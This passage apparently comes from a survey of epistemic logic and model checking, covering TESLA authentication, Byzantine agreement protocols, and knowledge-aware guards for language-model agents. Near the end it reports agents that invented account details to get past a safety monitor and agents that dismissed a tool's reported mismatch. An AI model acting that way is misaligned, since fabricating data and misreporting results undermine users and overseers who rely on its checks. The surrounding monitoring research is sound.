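Another of the seven properties is that S knows a packet it sends may fail to reach R. A further one is a counterpart of the third property for packets that I drops. MCMAS-X reported that all seven were true in every instance, as Lomuscio and Woźna had found by hand.

The property with K_R is equivalent in this model to the one without it, although Lomuscio and Woźna describe it as much stronger. Whether has_R(t_i) is true depends only on R's local state. By the reasoning behind the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, if sent_i is true whenever has_R(t_i) is, then R also knows sent_i whenever has_R(t_i) is true. Conversely, R can know only what is true, so the property with K_R implies the one without it.

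Only the third property needs awareness, but the published model does not support the reported result. R is aware of forgeries only in the state "stop", which it also reaches after a dropped packet.

| What I does to P_1 | R's packets before it stops | R's local state afterwards | Did I fake P′_1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaces it with P′_1 | P_0, P′_1, P_2 | stop | yes |
| drops it | P_0, P_2 | stop | no |

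Once R has stopped, it can no longer tell these cases apart, so it does not know that I faked a packet. Before it stops, it is not aware of the question. X_R faked_I(m) is therefore false at every state for every m, and so is D_R faked_I(m). The third property can then hold only if its premise is never true, which is the case if P_i stands for the sender's genuine packet, since I sends P′_i instead. If P_i stands for the forgery, the property fails as soon as I sends P′_1.

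The property about dropped packets fails for a different reason. Just after I drops P_1, R has only P_0, as it did before S sent P_1, so R does not yet know that a packet is missing. But D_R requires R to know this implicitly and immediately. A real receiver would notice from the schedule, but R's local state does not record which packet is due.

The files that MCMAS-X checked may have differed from the published definitions, although the published code fragment also has a single "stop" state. The model would be easy to repair. If R kept its packets when it stopped, it would still know that P′_1 was forged when it became aware of the question. To handle dropped packets, its local state would also have to record which packets were due. A user can detect an empty result of this kind by also checking E◇X_R faked_I(m), which is true only if R can reach explicit knowledge of the forgery.

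### The measurements

Lomuscio and colleagues wrote a C++ program that generates the input file for any number of packets. They ran MCMAS-X on a laptop with a 2.1 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory. The table gives six of their nine instances.

| Packets | Time (seconds) | Boolean variables | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 55 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 67 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 38 | 76 | 9.6 |
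| 200 | 92 | 85 | 10.7 |
| 320 | 190 | 91 | 15.7 |

The paper gives the size of the model for 200 packets as 2^85, or about 4 × 10^25. This figure counts every combination of values of the model's 85 variables. By the paper's formulas, S has 403 local states, R has 808 and I has 804, so encoding the current state takes only 29 of the variables. Another 29 describe the next state, and 27 describe the agents' actions.

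Far fewer states are reachable. Under the published transition rules, each further packet adds about eight reachable states: two if I forwards everything, four if I drops that packet and two if I fakes it. Even the instance with 320 packets therefore has only a few thousand reachable states, which a program could list one by one. MCMAS-X spent most of its time building the symbolic representation of the model. The measurements show that a symbolic check can include awareness sets at this scale, but they do not isolate the computation needed to evaluate awareness or test the tool on a large reachable state space.

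The check also covers only a limited number of packets. Lomuscio and colleagues say the limit does not matter because no attack depends on how many packets S broadcasts, but they do not prove this.

### Support in later tools

In 2007, Lomuscio and Penczek listed explicit knowledge among the extensions that MCMAS implements, but the main version of the tool did not keep it. The user manual for *MCMAS v1.2.2* covers time, individual and group knowledge, correct behaviour and strategies, but has no "Aware" section and no operator for explicit knowledge. The specification language in the 2015 MCMAS paper by Lomuscio and colleagues has no such operator either. Kong and Lomuscio's *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL∗K Specifications* (2017) extended the tool to a richer temporal logic instead. MCK, a model checker from the University of New South Wales, offers observational,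 clock and perfect-recall semantics, which vary what an agent remembers but not what it is aware of.

A user of MCMAS can still check explicit knowledge of particular formulas. Because A_R φ depends only on R's local state, the user can define an ordinary proposition, aware_φ, that is true in the local states where R should be aware of φ. The formula K_R φ ∧ aware_φ then has the same meaning as X_R φ, and D_R φ becomes E(K_R φ U (K_R φ ∧ aware_φ)). MCMAS-X makes such specifications shorter, but for a fixed list of formulas it adds no expressive power.

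The definition in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* would take more work to check, because a checker would have to follow chains of links from two relations until it found no new states, as it does for common knowledge.

### TESLA in satellite navigation

In 2024 the European satellite navigation system Galileo adopted a version of TESLA to authenticate its navigation messages. A satellite generates its keys in reverse order, computing each one by applying a one-way function to the key it will release next. A receiver that misses a key can therefore compute it from a later one, whereas in the variant Lomuscio and colleagues checked, a lost packet ends authentication.

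Boureanu and Wesemeyer (2025), in *Formally Verifying the Newest Versions of the GNSS-centric TESLA Protocol*, verified this version with Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. They limited the model to two satellites, five messages per chain and four chains per satellite. Tamarin proved all 19 lemmas in about 70 minutes on a laptop. They write that even the older versions of TESLA had not been formally verified. This overlooks the MCMAS-X study and two analyses from 2002 that the MCMAS-X study cites.

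None of the lemmas uses a knowledge operator. The main authentication lemma has the same form as the first property in the MCMAS-X study, which is that if a receiver accepts a message, a satellite sent it. The Tamarin model nevertheless tests the protocol more severely. Its attacker can replay messages late, and Boureanu and Wesemeyer prove that the receiver rejects a message that arrives outside its time interval, even if its MAC is correct. The intruder in the MCMAS-X model cannot delay packets, so that model cannot test the timing that TESLA depends on.

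## Checking and synthesising consensus protocols

A model checker can show whether a protocol is correct and whether it makes its agents wait longer than they need to. Researchers have tried this on consensus protocols, in which agents have to agree on a value although some of them may fail. Knowledge-based programs describe the earliest possible decisions in such protocols, which gives the checker an exact standard to compare a protocol with.

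### Agreement despite failures

In Byzantine agreement, each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t of them may be faulty. The nonfaulty agents must agree on a value that at least one agent preferred at the start. Simultaneous Byzantine agreement requires all nonfaulty agents to decide in the same round, which matters when several actuators control an aircraft, for example. Eventual Byzantine agreement lets them decide at different times, as long as they choose the same value.

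The agents work in synchronised rounds and can send a message to every other agent in each round. An agent that decides at time m has received the messages of rounds 1 to m. Researchers distinguish several kinds of failure:

- **Crash:** the agent stops during some round. Any subset of its messages in that round may still arrive, and it sends nothing afterwards.
- **Sending omission:** the agent may fail to send any of its messages in any round, but otherwise follows the protocol.
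- **General omission:** the agent may also fail to receive messages.
- **Byzantine failure:** the agent may do anything, including lie to some agents and collude with others.

The problem is named after Byzantine failures, but researchers also use the name when failures are milder. The results below concern crash and omission failures.

Like other simultaneous actions, a simultaneous decision requires common knowledge. Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement*, show that agents may know all the preferences and still be unable to decide. Suppose there are three agents, at most one can crash, all prefer 0, and nobody crashes. After one round, every agent has seen three 0s, but they do not yet have the common knowledge they need to decide.

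1. Agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 crashed after writing to agent 1 but before writing to agent 3.
2. If that happened, agent 3 does not know agent 2's preference. It cannot rule out that agent 2 preferred 1 and told agent 1 so.
3. If that happened, agent 1 has seen the preferences 0, 1, 0, and it cannot rule out that nobody crashed.

These steps lead from a run with preferences 0, 0, 0 to a run with preferences 0, 1, 0. Similar steps for the other two agents lead to a run in which everyone prefers 1. So at time 1 it is not common knowledge that anyone prefers 0, and the agents have to wait.

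### Common belief among the nonfaulty agents

An agent may be faulty without knowing it, for instance if some of its messages never left. The specification restricts only nonfaulty agents, so the condition for deciding has to allow for an agent's uncertainty about whether it is faulty. Let B_i φ mean K_i(i is nonfaulty ⇒ φ), so that agent i believes φ on the assumption that it is nonfaulty. Common belief, CB φ, is defined like common knowledge, with B_i in place of K_i and the nonfaulty agents as the group. If at least one agent is always nonfaulty, any φ that is common belief is true.

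Let ∃v mean that some agent started with the preference v. The knowledge-based program for simultaneous agreement is:

wait until B_i CB(∃v) is true for some v, then decide on the least such v.

No correct protocol lets an agent decide before this condition is true. The argument is the same as for the two generals, with belief in place of knowledge. An agent that decides v believes that all nonfaulty agents are deciding v, so it is common belief among them that they are all deciding v. They may decide v only if some agent preferred it, so ∃v is also common belief.

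The condition is also sufficient. If CB(∃v) is true, every nonfaulty agent believes it, because common belief, like common knowledge, is a fixed point. The condition therefore becomes true for all nonfaulty agents at the same time and for the same values, so they all pick the same least value.

Some earlier analyses applied these definitions to agents that never fail, and others to agents that have not failed yet. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, proves that for crash and omission failures the choice affects neither the specification nor the program, provided that at least one agent never fails. At any point, a run could continue without further failures, so the agents that have not failed yet might never fail.

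### Wasted failures

How soon ∃v becomes common belief depends on what the agents tell each other. They learn the most in a full-information protocol, in which every agent sends its complete local state to all the others in every round and stores everything it receives. Common belief about the initial preferences then arises at least as early as under any other protocol, given the same preferences and failures.

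Dwork and Moses (1986), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, worked out exactly when this happens if agents can only crash. Their argument relies on clean rounds, in which the surviving agents discover no new crash, even by pooling their information. After a clean round, all survivors have the same information about the initial preferences. At most t agents can crash, so at least one of the first t + 1 rounds is clean. At time t + 1 it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred, and the agents can decide.

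They can decide earlier if many agents crash early. Suppose that at time m the survivors' pooled information reveals k crashes. Only t − k more can happen, so one of the next t − k + 1 rounds must be clean. The last of these rounds ends at time

m + (t − k + 1) = t + 1 − (k − m).

To prevent clean rounds for as long as possible, an adversary should let the survivors discover exactly one crash per round. Any additional crashes are wasted. The waste, W, is the largest value that k − m reaches during the run, starting from 0 at time 0. The nonfaulty agents first have the common knowledge they need at time

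min(t + 1, n − 1) − W.

The limit n − 1 applies because after n − 1 rounds without a clean one, at most one agent would survive, so no two survivors could disagree. The waste is greatest if all t possible crashes become visible in the first round. In that case, if t is at least 1 and at least two agents are sure to survive, W is t − 1 and the survivors decide at time 2, however large t is.

### The best use of limited information

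Full-information protocols use a lot of memory. If each of ten agents starts with one bit and every message arrives, each agent must store a million bits after six rounds. For crashes and sending omissions, agents can instead store a compact graph of who heard from whom, and compute the decision condition in polynomial time. For general omissions, the computation is NP-hard according to van der Meyden's slides, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

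Practical protocols therefore send less, and a designer can ask whether the agents make the best use of what they send. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023), in *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, make this question precise by separating the information exchange from the decision rule. They compare decision rules that use the same exchange, in runs with the same preferences and failures. A correct rule is optimum if no correct rule ever decides earlier. It is optimal if no other correct rule decides at least as early in every run and earlier in some. Several rules can be optimal without any of them being optimum.

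For simultaneous agreement, van der Meyden proves that the knowledge-based program gives an optimum rule if the agents' messages do not depend on their decisions. If messages can reveal that an agent has decided, but not which value it chose, the rule is still optimal, though it may not be optimum.

His counterexample has four agents, up to three of which may omit messages. Undecided agents report which agents they know to be faulty, and agents that have decided send only empty messages. In round 1, agents 1, 2 and 3 all fail to send their messages to agent 1, including agent 1's message to itself, and no other failures occur. Agent 1 now knows that it is faulty. It therefore believes every formula, since B_i φ is vacuously true, and the program makes it decide at once, after which it sends only empty messages. Agent 4, the only nonfaulty agent, never hears of the failures, so it cannot decide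 at time 2. If agent 1 had delayed its decision and reported the three faulty agents in round 2, agent 4 would have known at time 2 that every other agent was faulty and could have decided.

Van der Meyden suggests that a better program would have to let faulty agents consider how deciding now rather than later would affect the others. That requires counterfactual tests like those for redundant messages, and a program with such tests might have no implementation or several.

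### A textbook protocol that waits too long

Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, tested published protocols against the knowledge-based programs. They used the model checker MCK with clock semantics, under which each of these programs has exactly one implementation. MCK can help to find it in two ways:

- **Model checking:** the user proposes a test on the agent's variables, and MCK checks whether it is true exactly when the knowledge test is.
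- **Synthesis:** the user leaves blanks in the agents' program and gives the knowledge formula that each blank has to match. MCK computes a suitable test on the agent's variables.

The first protocol they examined was FloodSet, from Nancy Lynch's textbook *Distributed Algorithms*. Each agent keeps the set of values it has seen, sends this set to everyone in every round, and adds the values it receives. At time t + 1 it decides on the lowest value in the set.

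With three agents and one possible crash, MCK filled in the blanks for time 1 with "false", which agrees with the chain of possibilities above. For time 2, it produced the test "the agent has seen v". Agents following FloodSet's rule also decide at time 2.

With three agents and two possible crashes, FloodSet waits until time 3, but MCK found that the agents can already decide at time 2. By then, either one of the two rounds was clean or an agent crashed in each, leaving only one survivor. The researchers replaced the textbook's stopping time with:

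- time n − 1 if t ≥ n − 1,
- time t + 1 if t < n − 1.

MCK confirmed this condition in every instance it could finish, and the tests it synthesised were equivalent to it. The textbook's rule was safe, but it was slower than necessary only when at most one agent is sure to survive. With t = n − 1, the correction saves one round. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden note that a construction from 1990 already leads to a protocol with this stopping time, although they know of no earlier statement of the result in this form.

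In a variant from 2017, each agent also counts the messages it receives in the latest round, including its own. MCK showed that these agents can sometimes decide even earlier. If an agent's count is 1, everyone else has crashed. Common belief among the nonfaulty agents then reduces to that agent's own knowledge, so it can decide at once. A count of 2 is not enough. The published condition for this variant is

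count ≤ 1, or time t if t ≥ n − 1, or time t + 1 if t < n − 1.

### Checking the conditions against a general proof

MCK can examine only particular values of n and t. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, proved the stopping conditions for any number of agents, assuming crash failures:

| Exchange | Agents can decide as soon as |
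|---|---|
| FloodSet | the time is at least min(t + 1, n − 1) |
| FloodSet with a count | the time is at least min(t + 1, n − 1), or n − 1 messages are missing in the latest round |

The first row is the corrected FloodSet condition in a shorter form. The minimum is n − 1 if t ≥ n − 1, and t + 1 otherwise.

For the counting variant, n − 1 missing messages are the same as a count of 1. The time limits also agree if t ≤ n − 1, but they differ if t = n, a case that the MCK experiments include. In that case, the published condition makes an agent with a count above 1 wait until time n, while a FloodSet agent can decide at time n − 1. This cannot be right, because an agent that counts messages has all the information of a FloodSet agent and more. "Time t" is probably a misprint for "time n − 1". The general proof does not settle this case directly, since its failure model assumes t < n.

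In simultaneous agreement, remembering earlier counts does not help agents decide sooner. MCK found no earlier decision when agents also stored the previous count, and Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues proved that even a complete history of counts gives no improvement. In eventual agreement, however, the difference between two successive counts does permit earlier decisions.

Other information is more useful. In Vectorized FloodSet, a protocol from 2002, each agent records which agent held each preference and sends only what it has newly learned. An agent missing β preferences can decide once the time exceeds min(t + 1, n − 1) − max(1, β), whereas the original protocol always waits until time t + 1. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues designed a new protocol, SendWaste, in which each agent estimates the waste by subtracting the round number from the number of messages missing in that round. The agent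 passes on the largest estimate it has made or received, and decides at time min(t + 1, n − 1) minus that estimate.

The next table applies the formulas to ten agents, up to five of which may crash. An agent that crashes sends nothing in the round in which it crashes.

| Protocol | No crashes | Four crash in round 1 | Three crash in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet, with or without a count | time 6 | time 6 | time 6 |
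| Vectorized FloodSet | time 6 | time 3 | time 6 |
| SendWaste | time 6 | time 3 | time 5 |
| Dwork–Moses | time 6 | time 3 | time 5 |

Vectorized FloodSet gains nothing from crashes in round 2, because everyone already has the crashed agents' preferences and an agent with nothing new to report sends no message anyway. SendWaste never decides more than one round later than the Dwork–Moses protocol, which is optimum among all protocols. It can decide a round later because each agent counts only the messages that it misses itself. If one agent misses a message from X and another misses one from Y, their pooled information reveals two crashes, but each has counted only one. But SendWaste's messages contain only the set of values seen and a number, whereas a Dwork–Moses message may have to list up to t crashed agents.

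### Deciding at different times

In eventual agreement, one agent's decision can inform another's. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden give this program for agents that prefer 0 or 1 and may omit messages. An agent that has not yet decided acts as follows:

- It decides 0 if it prefers 0 or knows that some agent has just decided 0.
- Otherwise, it decides 1 if it knows that no agent is deciding 0.
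- Otherwise, it waits.

Under the program, news that an agent prefers 0 counts only if it arrives through a chain of agents, each of which decided 0 as soon as the news reached it. A simpler rule, deciding 0 on learning that anyone prefers 0, is unsafe because a faulty agent could hide its preference for 0 for several rounds and then reveal it to a single agent just before another agent decides 1.

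The program is optimal for two exchanges that use little communication. In the minimal exchange, agents send only their decisions, which takes n² bits in total. In the basic exchange, undecided agents that prefer 1 also report that preference in every round, which takes at most on the order of n²t bits. A standard full-information protocol needs on the order of n⁴t² bits.

The additional information can save many rounds. Suppose all 20 agents prefer 1, and ten of them are faulty and never send anything. With full information, each nonfaulty agent knows at time 1 who is faulty. This is common knowledge among the nonfaulty agents at time 2, so they can decide then. Under either economical exchange, they wait until time 11. If nothing fails, however, the basic exchange is as fast as full information, and all agents decide by time 1. Since most runs of a typical system have no failures, Alpturer,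 Halpern and van der Meyden doubt that full information is worth the extra resources it requires.

### How far the automated checks scale

Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden ran MCK on a single core of a 3.7 GHz desktop processor and stopped each computation after ten minutes. The table shows which instances finished.

| Protocol | Model checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | up to 5 agents for all t, and 6 agents for t = 1 | up to 4 agents for all t, and 5 agents for t ≤ 2 |
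| FloodSet with a count | up to 4 agents for all t | up to 3 agents for all t, and 4 agents for t ≤ 2 |
| FloodSet with the previous count too | up to 3 agents | |
| Dwork–Moses | 2 agents | |
| Eventual agreement, minimal exchange | | up to 3 agents |
| Eventual agreement, basic exchange | | 2 agents |

Adding a single agent or possible failure can keep MCK from finishing in time. It checked FloodSet with six agents and one possible failure in 73 seconds, but did not finish with two possible failures. It checked the Dwork–Moses protocol for two agents in less than a second, but for three agents it ran out of time even when the model covered only one round. A longer time limit would not have helped much. In earlier trials, a few more instances finished within five hours, but many ran for up to two days without a result.

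Synthesis reaches its limit sooner than model checking. With four agents and four possible failures, MCK took about 3 seconds to check FloodSet's condition and 5 minutes 40 seconds to synthesise it.

The researchers attribute the growth partly to the n(n − 1) messages in each round. They estimate that the binary decision diagrams MCK uses can usually handle only 100 to 200 Boolean variables.

Checking a protocol without reference to knowledge is much easier. MCK took 2 minutes 5 seconds to check the temporal specification of simultaneous agreement for the Dwork–Moses protocol with five agents and four possible failures. This specification covers whether the agents decide together and on a permitted value, but not whether they could have decided earlier. Part of the difference in speed comes from the algorithm. MCK used bounded model checking for the temporal check, which cannot handle the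 knowledge tests because they contain common belief and negated knowledge.

Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden recommend synthesising a rule for the smallest instances, guessing the general condition from the results, testing the guess by model checking on slightly larger instances, and then proving it by hand. This can work, as with FloodSet, where an instance with only three agents was enough to reveal the unnecessary wait. The proof is still essential, and for these stopping conditions it covers only crash failures.

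## Applying the framework to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a large language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or messaging another agent. A team of such agents fits the description of a distributed system, since each agent has its own information and they coordinate by messages. But the research on how these agents store and lose information does not use interpreted systems, so matching its terms to local states, runs and facts is an inference.

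### Local states, runs and facts

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. As *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) explains, the program must therefore put whatever the model needs into the context, the text it sends with each call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's internal state more broadly, to include the messages the agent has received, the model's responses, tool calls and their results, and anything else the program's code tracks. A modeller can take the local state to be either the current context or everything the program has stored, including old transcripts that the model does not see.

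*Position* (2025) argues against treating language-model agents as normal agents, and objects that language models lack the usual concept of state. This objection applies only to the model, because the program around it has a state that changes from step to step.

Shared memory belongs in the environment, and an agent's local state should contain only what the agent has read from it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th. In this framework, the agent did not know the current date when it booked. It would have known if a lock had prevented changes until it finished. A shared store can also be a channel between agents that have not been told about it, as in the experiments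 in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026). A modeller who treats such a store as private memory will miss that channel.

Choosing the runs is harder. Language models usually sample their output at random, so almost any text has some chance of appearing. A language model can write "I have the file" when it does not have it, whereas R in the bit-transmission problem never acknowledges a bit it has not received. The model's message alone therefore does not give the recipient knowledge. The designer can have ordinary code send the confirmation instead, or the modeller can leave out unlikely runs, but then K_i describes belief rather than knowledge. Khan assumes that a model's output is a function of what the agent has read and the tools it can see. Some production systems enforce this by replaying recorded executions, but Khan acknowledges that the outputs of deployed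 models vary.

Facts such as "build 7 passed its tests" are easier to define as properties of the global state than facts such as "the other agent understood the plan". Automatic translation from ordinary language is unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which 96.1% of translations into a formal planning language were syntactically correct, but at most 34.2% had the right meaning.

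### A test result that drops out of the context

Suppose a tester and a deployer are both language-model agents. At time 1, ordinary code sends the deployer the tester's result for build 7. The deployer then reads a log and a configuration file, neither of which depends on the result. The deployer's local state is its context, which has room for its instructions and two other items, so the program drops the older of those two when a third arrives.

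| Time | Context if the build passed | Context if the build failed | Does the deployer know the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | instructions | instructions | no |
| 1 | instructions, "passed" | instructions, "failed" | yes |
| 2 | instructions, "passed", log | instructions, "failed", log | yes |
| 3 | instructions, log, configuration | instructions, log, configuration | no |

At time 3 the deployer has the same local state in both runs but reached it through different earlier local states, so it does not have perfect recall. It no longer knows a stable fact that it once knew. The tester cannot assume that the deployer still knows the result just because the tester sent it.

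If the local state also included a stored transcript, the deployer would still know the result implicitly. But programs rarely go back to the full transcript. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes per query. Most agents instead replace the history with a summary, a step called context compaction, and base each new summary on the last.

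The deployer would keep its knowledge if the summary included the word "passed". But the program has to write the summary before it knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary sufficient to answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is as long as the shortest one-way message that would let another party answer them. They also gave Anthropic's compaction service a context listing 15,000 items and told it that they would ask only whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were about as accurate as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

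A list of 15,000 items is a severe test, and many tasks need much less information. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for small programs that update a compact record after each observation. The programs reduced the model's average input by up to 71% in one simulated environment and 57% in another, with no detectable change in success. The researchers judged each record by task performance, so the agents may have lost knowledge that these tasks did not require.

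A model may fail to use even information that is in its context. At time 2 of the run where build 7 failed, the deployer implicitly knows that it failed, but the model may still request deployment. *PARLEY* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two agents had to make their grids match. A tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed an error in the tool. The agents implicitly knew that the grids differed if and only if the tool is right in every run of the system.

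One could test a language model for explicit knowledge by asking it questions, as algorithmic knowledge does, but the model can answer wrongly, so the test would measure belief. The question also becomes part of the context and may draw the model's attention to a fact it would otherwise have ignored.

### Verifying workflows that contain a model

Dantas and colleagues' AgentVerify treats the language model as a non-deterministic component of a finite-state machine. The model checker considers every output the machine allows at each step, so it does not have to predict what the model will write. If the deployer's workflow lets the model choose whether to deploy or wait, the checker follows both choices. The rule "never deploy a failed build" then holds only if ordinary code checks the test result before deployment, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's judgement.

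This method requires a finite workflow that the designer specifies in advance. AgentProof, another tool in the survey, checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it cannot check plans that a model generates while running.

The survey includes two studies that verify multi-agent systems, AgentVerify and a study that combines several robots into a single automaton. Both reduce the system to a single thread. Evaluating K_i requires a separate local state for each agent, which a single-threaded model does not by itself provide. This finding about single-threading covers only the studies in the survey, and a repeated search found 11 relevant records that the survey had missed.

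Checking strategic abilities is undecidable under imperfect information with perfect recall, which Dantas and colleagues describe as the realistic case for language-model agents. Imperfect information is realistic because agents do not see each other's reasoning, but perfect recall is unrealistic if the program discards part of the context. A bounded context makes the number of local states finite, but a context of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000,000 values. A practical check would therefore need a much coarser description of the local state.

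A monitor can avoid exploring all runs by following one conversation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier that tracks which situations are still possible after each statement. In its version of the muddy children puzzle, which has three children, two of them muddy, the number of possible situations falls from 8 to 7, then 4, then 1. The puzzle suits this method because every statement is a public announcement with an exact meaning.

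### Checking knowledge before a call

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi et al., September 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests actions and a separate component, the guard, decides whether to permit them. The guard checks each action's precondition against an exact symbolic record, not the model's summary of events.

The formal part uses gossip, a standard setting in which each agent starts with one secret and two agents who call each other share all the secrets they have. Agent a's local state is its view of a series of calls. The view includes what a learned from each call, because the list of a's own calls doesn't determine what it knows. For example, a learns more from calling c if c has already spoken to b.

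Suppose there are three agents, and the model proposes a call between a and b on the condition that a does not know b's secret. The guard permits the call and records that both agents now have both secrets. If the model proposes the same call again, the guard rejects it and reports which condition failed.

Nasiri and colleagues also give each agent positive weights for how likely it considers each series of calls, and define knowledge as probability one. They prove these results about the abstraction:

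- **Weights do not affect knowledge.** A fact has probability one exactly when it is true after every series the agent considers possible, whatever the positive weights.
- **The guard's check is decidable in a restricted case.** The condition must not nest one knowledge operator inside another, and every finite series of calls must be possible.
- **Progress has a conditional bound.** Suppose that the goal is at most B steps away, that no call increases this distance, and that the model always has a probability of at least ε of proposing a permitted call that reduces it. The expected number of proposals is then at most B/ε.

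The decidability theorem does not cover common knowledge, probability thresholds or arbitrary tool use, and free-form messages have no formal meaning in the model. Nasiri and colleagues report no implementation. They describe the effects of the design's learning components as hypotheses and say that experiments are under way.

A refusal can also convey information that the formal view leaves out. Suppose a may call b only if c does not have b's secret. If the guard refuses and names this condition, a can infer that c has b's secret. But the refused call does not enter the history, so in the formal model a's knowledge stays the same. Conditions about a's own knowledge avoid this problem, because a already knows whether they are true.

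The bound on progress holds only if the model proposes useful calls after a refusal, which may not happen. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, often because they kept inventing account details to get past the block.

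### Acting on what others know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use what they can report about their partners' knowledge. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house. Most involve two or three agents, who have private information, cannot enter every room and can send only a few messages. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows. They discarded tasks that agents failed even when given all the private information, so that failures would reflect problems with coordination rather than with moving around the house.

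The researchers ran seven models three times on each task. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model solved any task in all three runs, although the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. These figures use different standards, because the 45.0% does not require success in all three runs. Averaging the published single-run scores over the seven models gives a fairer comparison:

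| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Answered the belief question correctly | 19.1% | 45.0% |

The average gap between reporting and acting therefore appears only on the hard tasks. An automated generator wrote these from examples, 90% of which were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. This selection helps explain the low success rate, but not why the belief scores are higher. Juneja and colleagues manually reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

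*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose instructions were meant to make it common knowledge who knew what. Two players, each with an assigned profession, have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. A chef and a surgeon might see "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "time".

| What the players know | Expected choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
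| Both know each other's profession | the word related to both ("knife") | the best coordination rates, though most models missed the expected word in over half the games |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | the surgeon's word ("scalpel") | about 20–30% success for most models |
| Neither knows the other's profession | the unrelated common word ("time") | 10–30% for most models when told to consider the other's knowledge, and almost universal failure otherwise |

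Fourteen models played 90 games each, 1,260 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions, but did poorly in the last unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. When only one player knew the other's profession, most failures occurred because that player did not account for the other's ignorance.

The last condition is weaker evidence about knowledge, because players can understand their shared ignorance and still disagree about which word stands out. Rocca and colleagues therefore also analysed the models' written reasoning and found that models often confused their own knowledge with the other player's. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also generated the scenarios and judged the reasoning.

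In this experiment the researchers supplied the common knowledge. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Tianqi Song and colleagues propose testing whether agents can establish it themselves while finding the key to a door. They give expected results but no data. Their criteria for common knowledge are matching beliefs about the key and about each other's beliefs, explicit acknowledgements, and three turns without a change of mind. Agents could meet all of these with only finitely many levels of nested knowledge, which is not enough for common knowledge.

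### Explicit models or behavioural tests

Researchers disagree about whether teams of language-model agents need explicit models of knowledge. Nasiri and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper in which La Malfa and colleagues argue that current systems use the vocabulary of multi-agent research but often don't represent what agents know about each other. Without that representation, a designer cannot state or enforce a condition such as "call b only if you lack b's secret".

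Chittepu and colleagues take a behavioural approach to the related question of what an agent should remember. They require only that the agent's success rate fall by no more than a set margin, because many courses of action can complete a task.

Adding explicit beliefs to the agents themselves has had mixed results. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some versions the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. In others they wrote down their beliefs about the city, and a logic solver checked these for contradictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the expectations about others and got worse with the checked beliefs added. GPT-4o did well in every version. All five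 models tested are now old. The solver could also detect only beliefs that contradicted each other, not false beliefs that were consistent.

Good performance does not show that an agent has tracked what its partner knows. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a storytelling game in which two copies of a model were given the same stories but not told who else had them. Gemini 2.5 Pro often used the stories in its clues and scored better as a result, but it showed little sign of having inferred that its partner knew them. It might do the same with a partner that had never seen the stories, and a test that always paired it with an informed partner would miss this.

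Behavioural tests are enough to compare success rates on a fixed set of tasks. They cannot establish that the deployer will never release a failed build, because they cover only some of the possible runs. That guarantee requires a model of the workflow and code that enforces the rule, but the language model does not need to represent anyone's knowledge. Explicit models also help in designing the tests. Juneja and colleagues used nested knowledge operators to specify who had to know what in each task, and in a manual check, 49 of 50 tasks had the intended depth of nesting.
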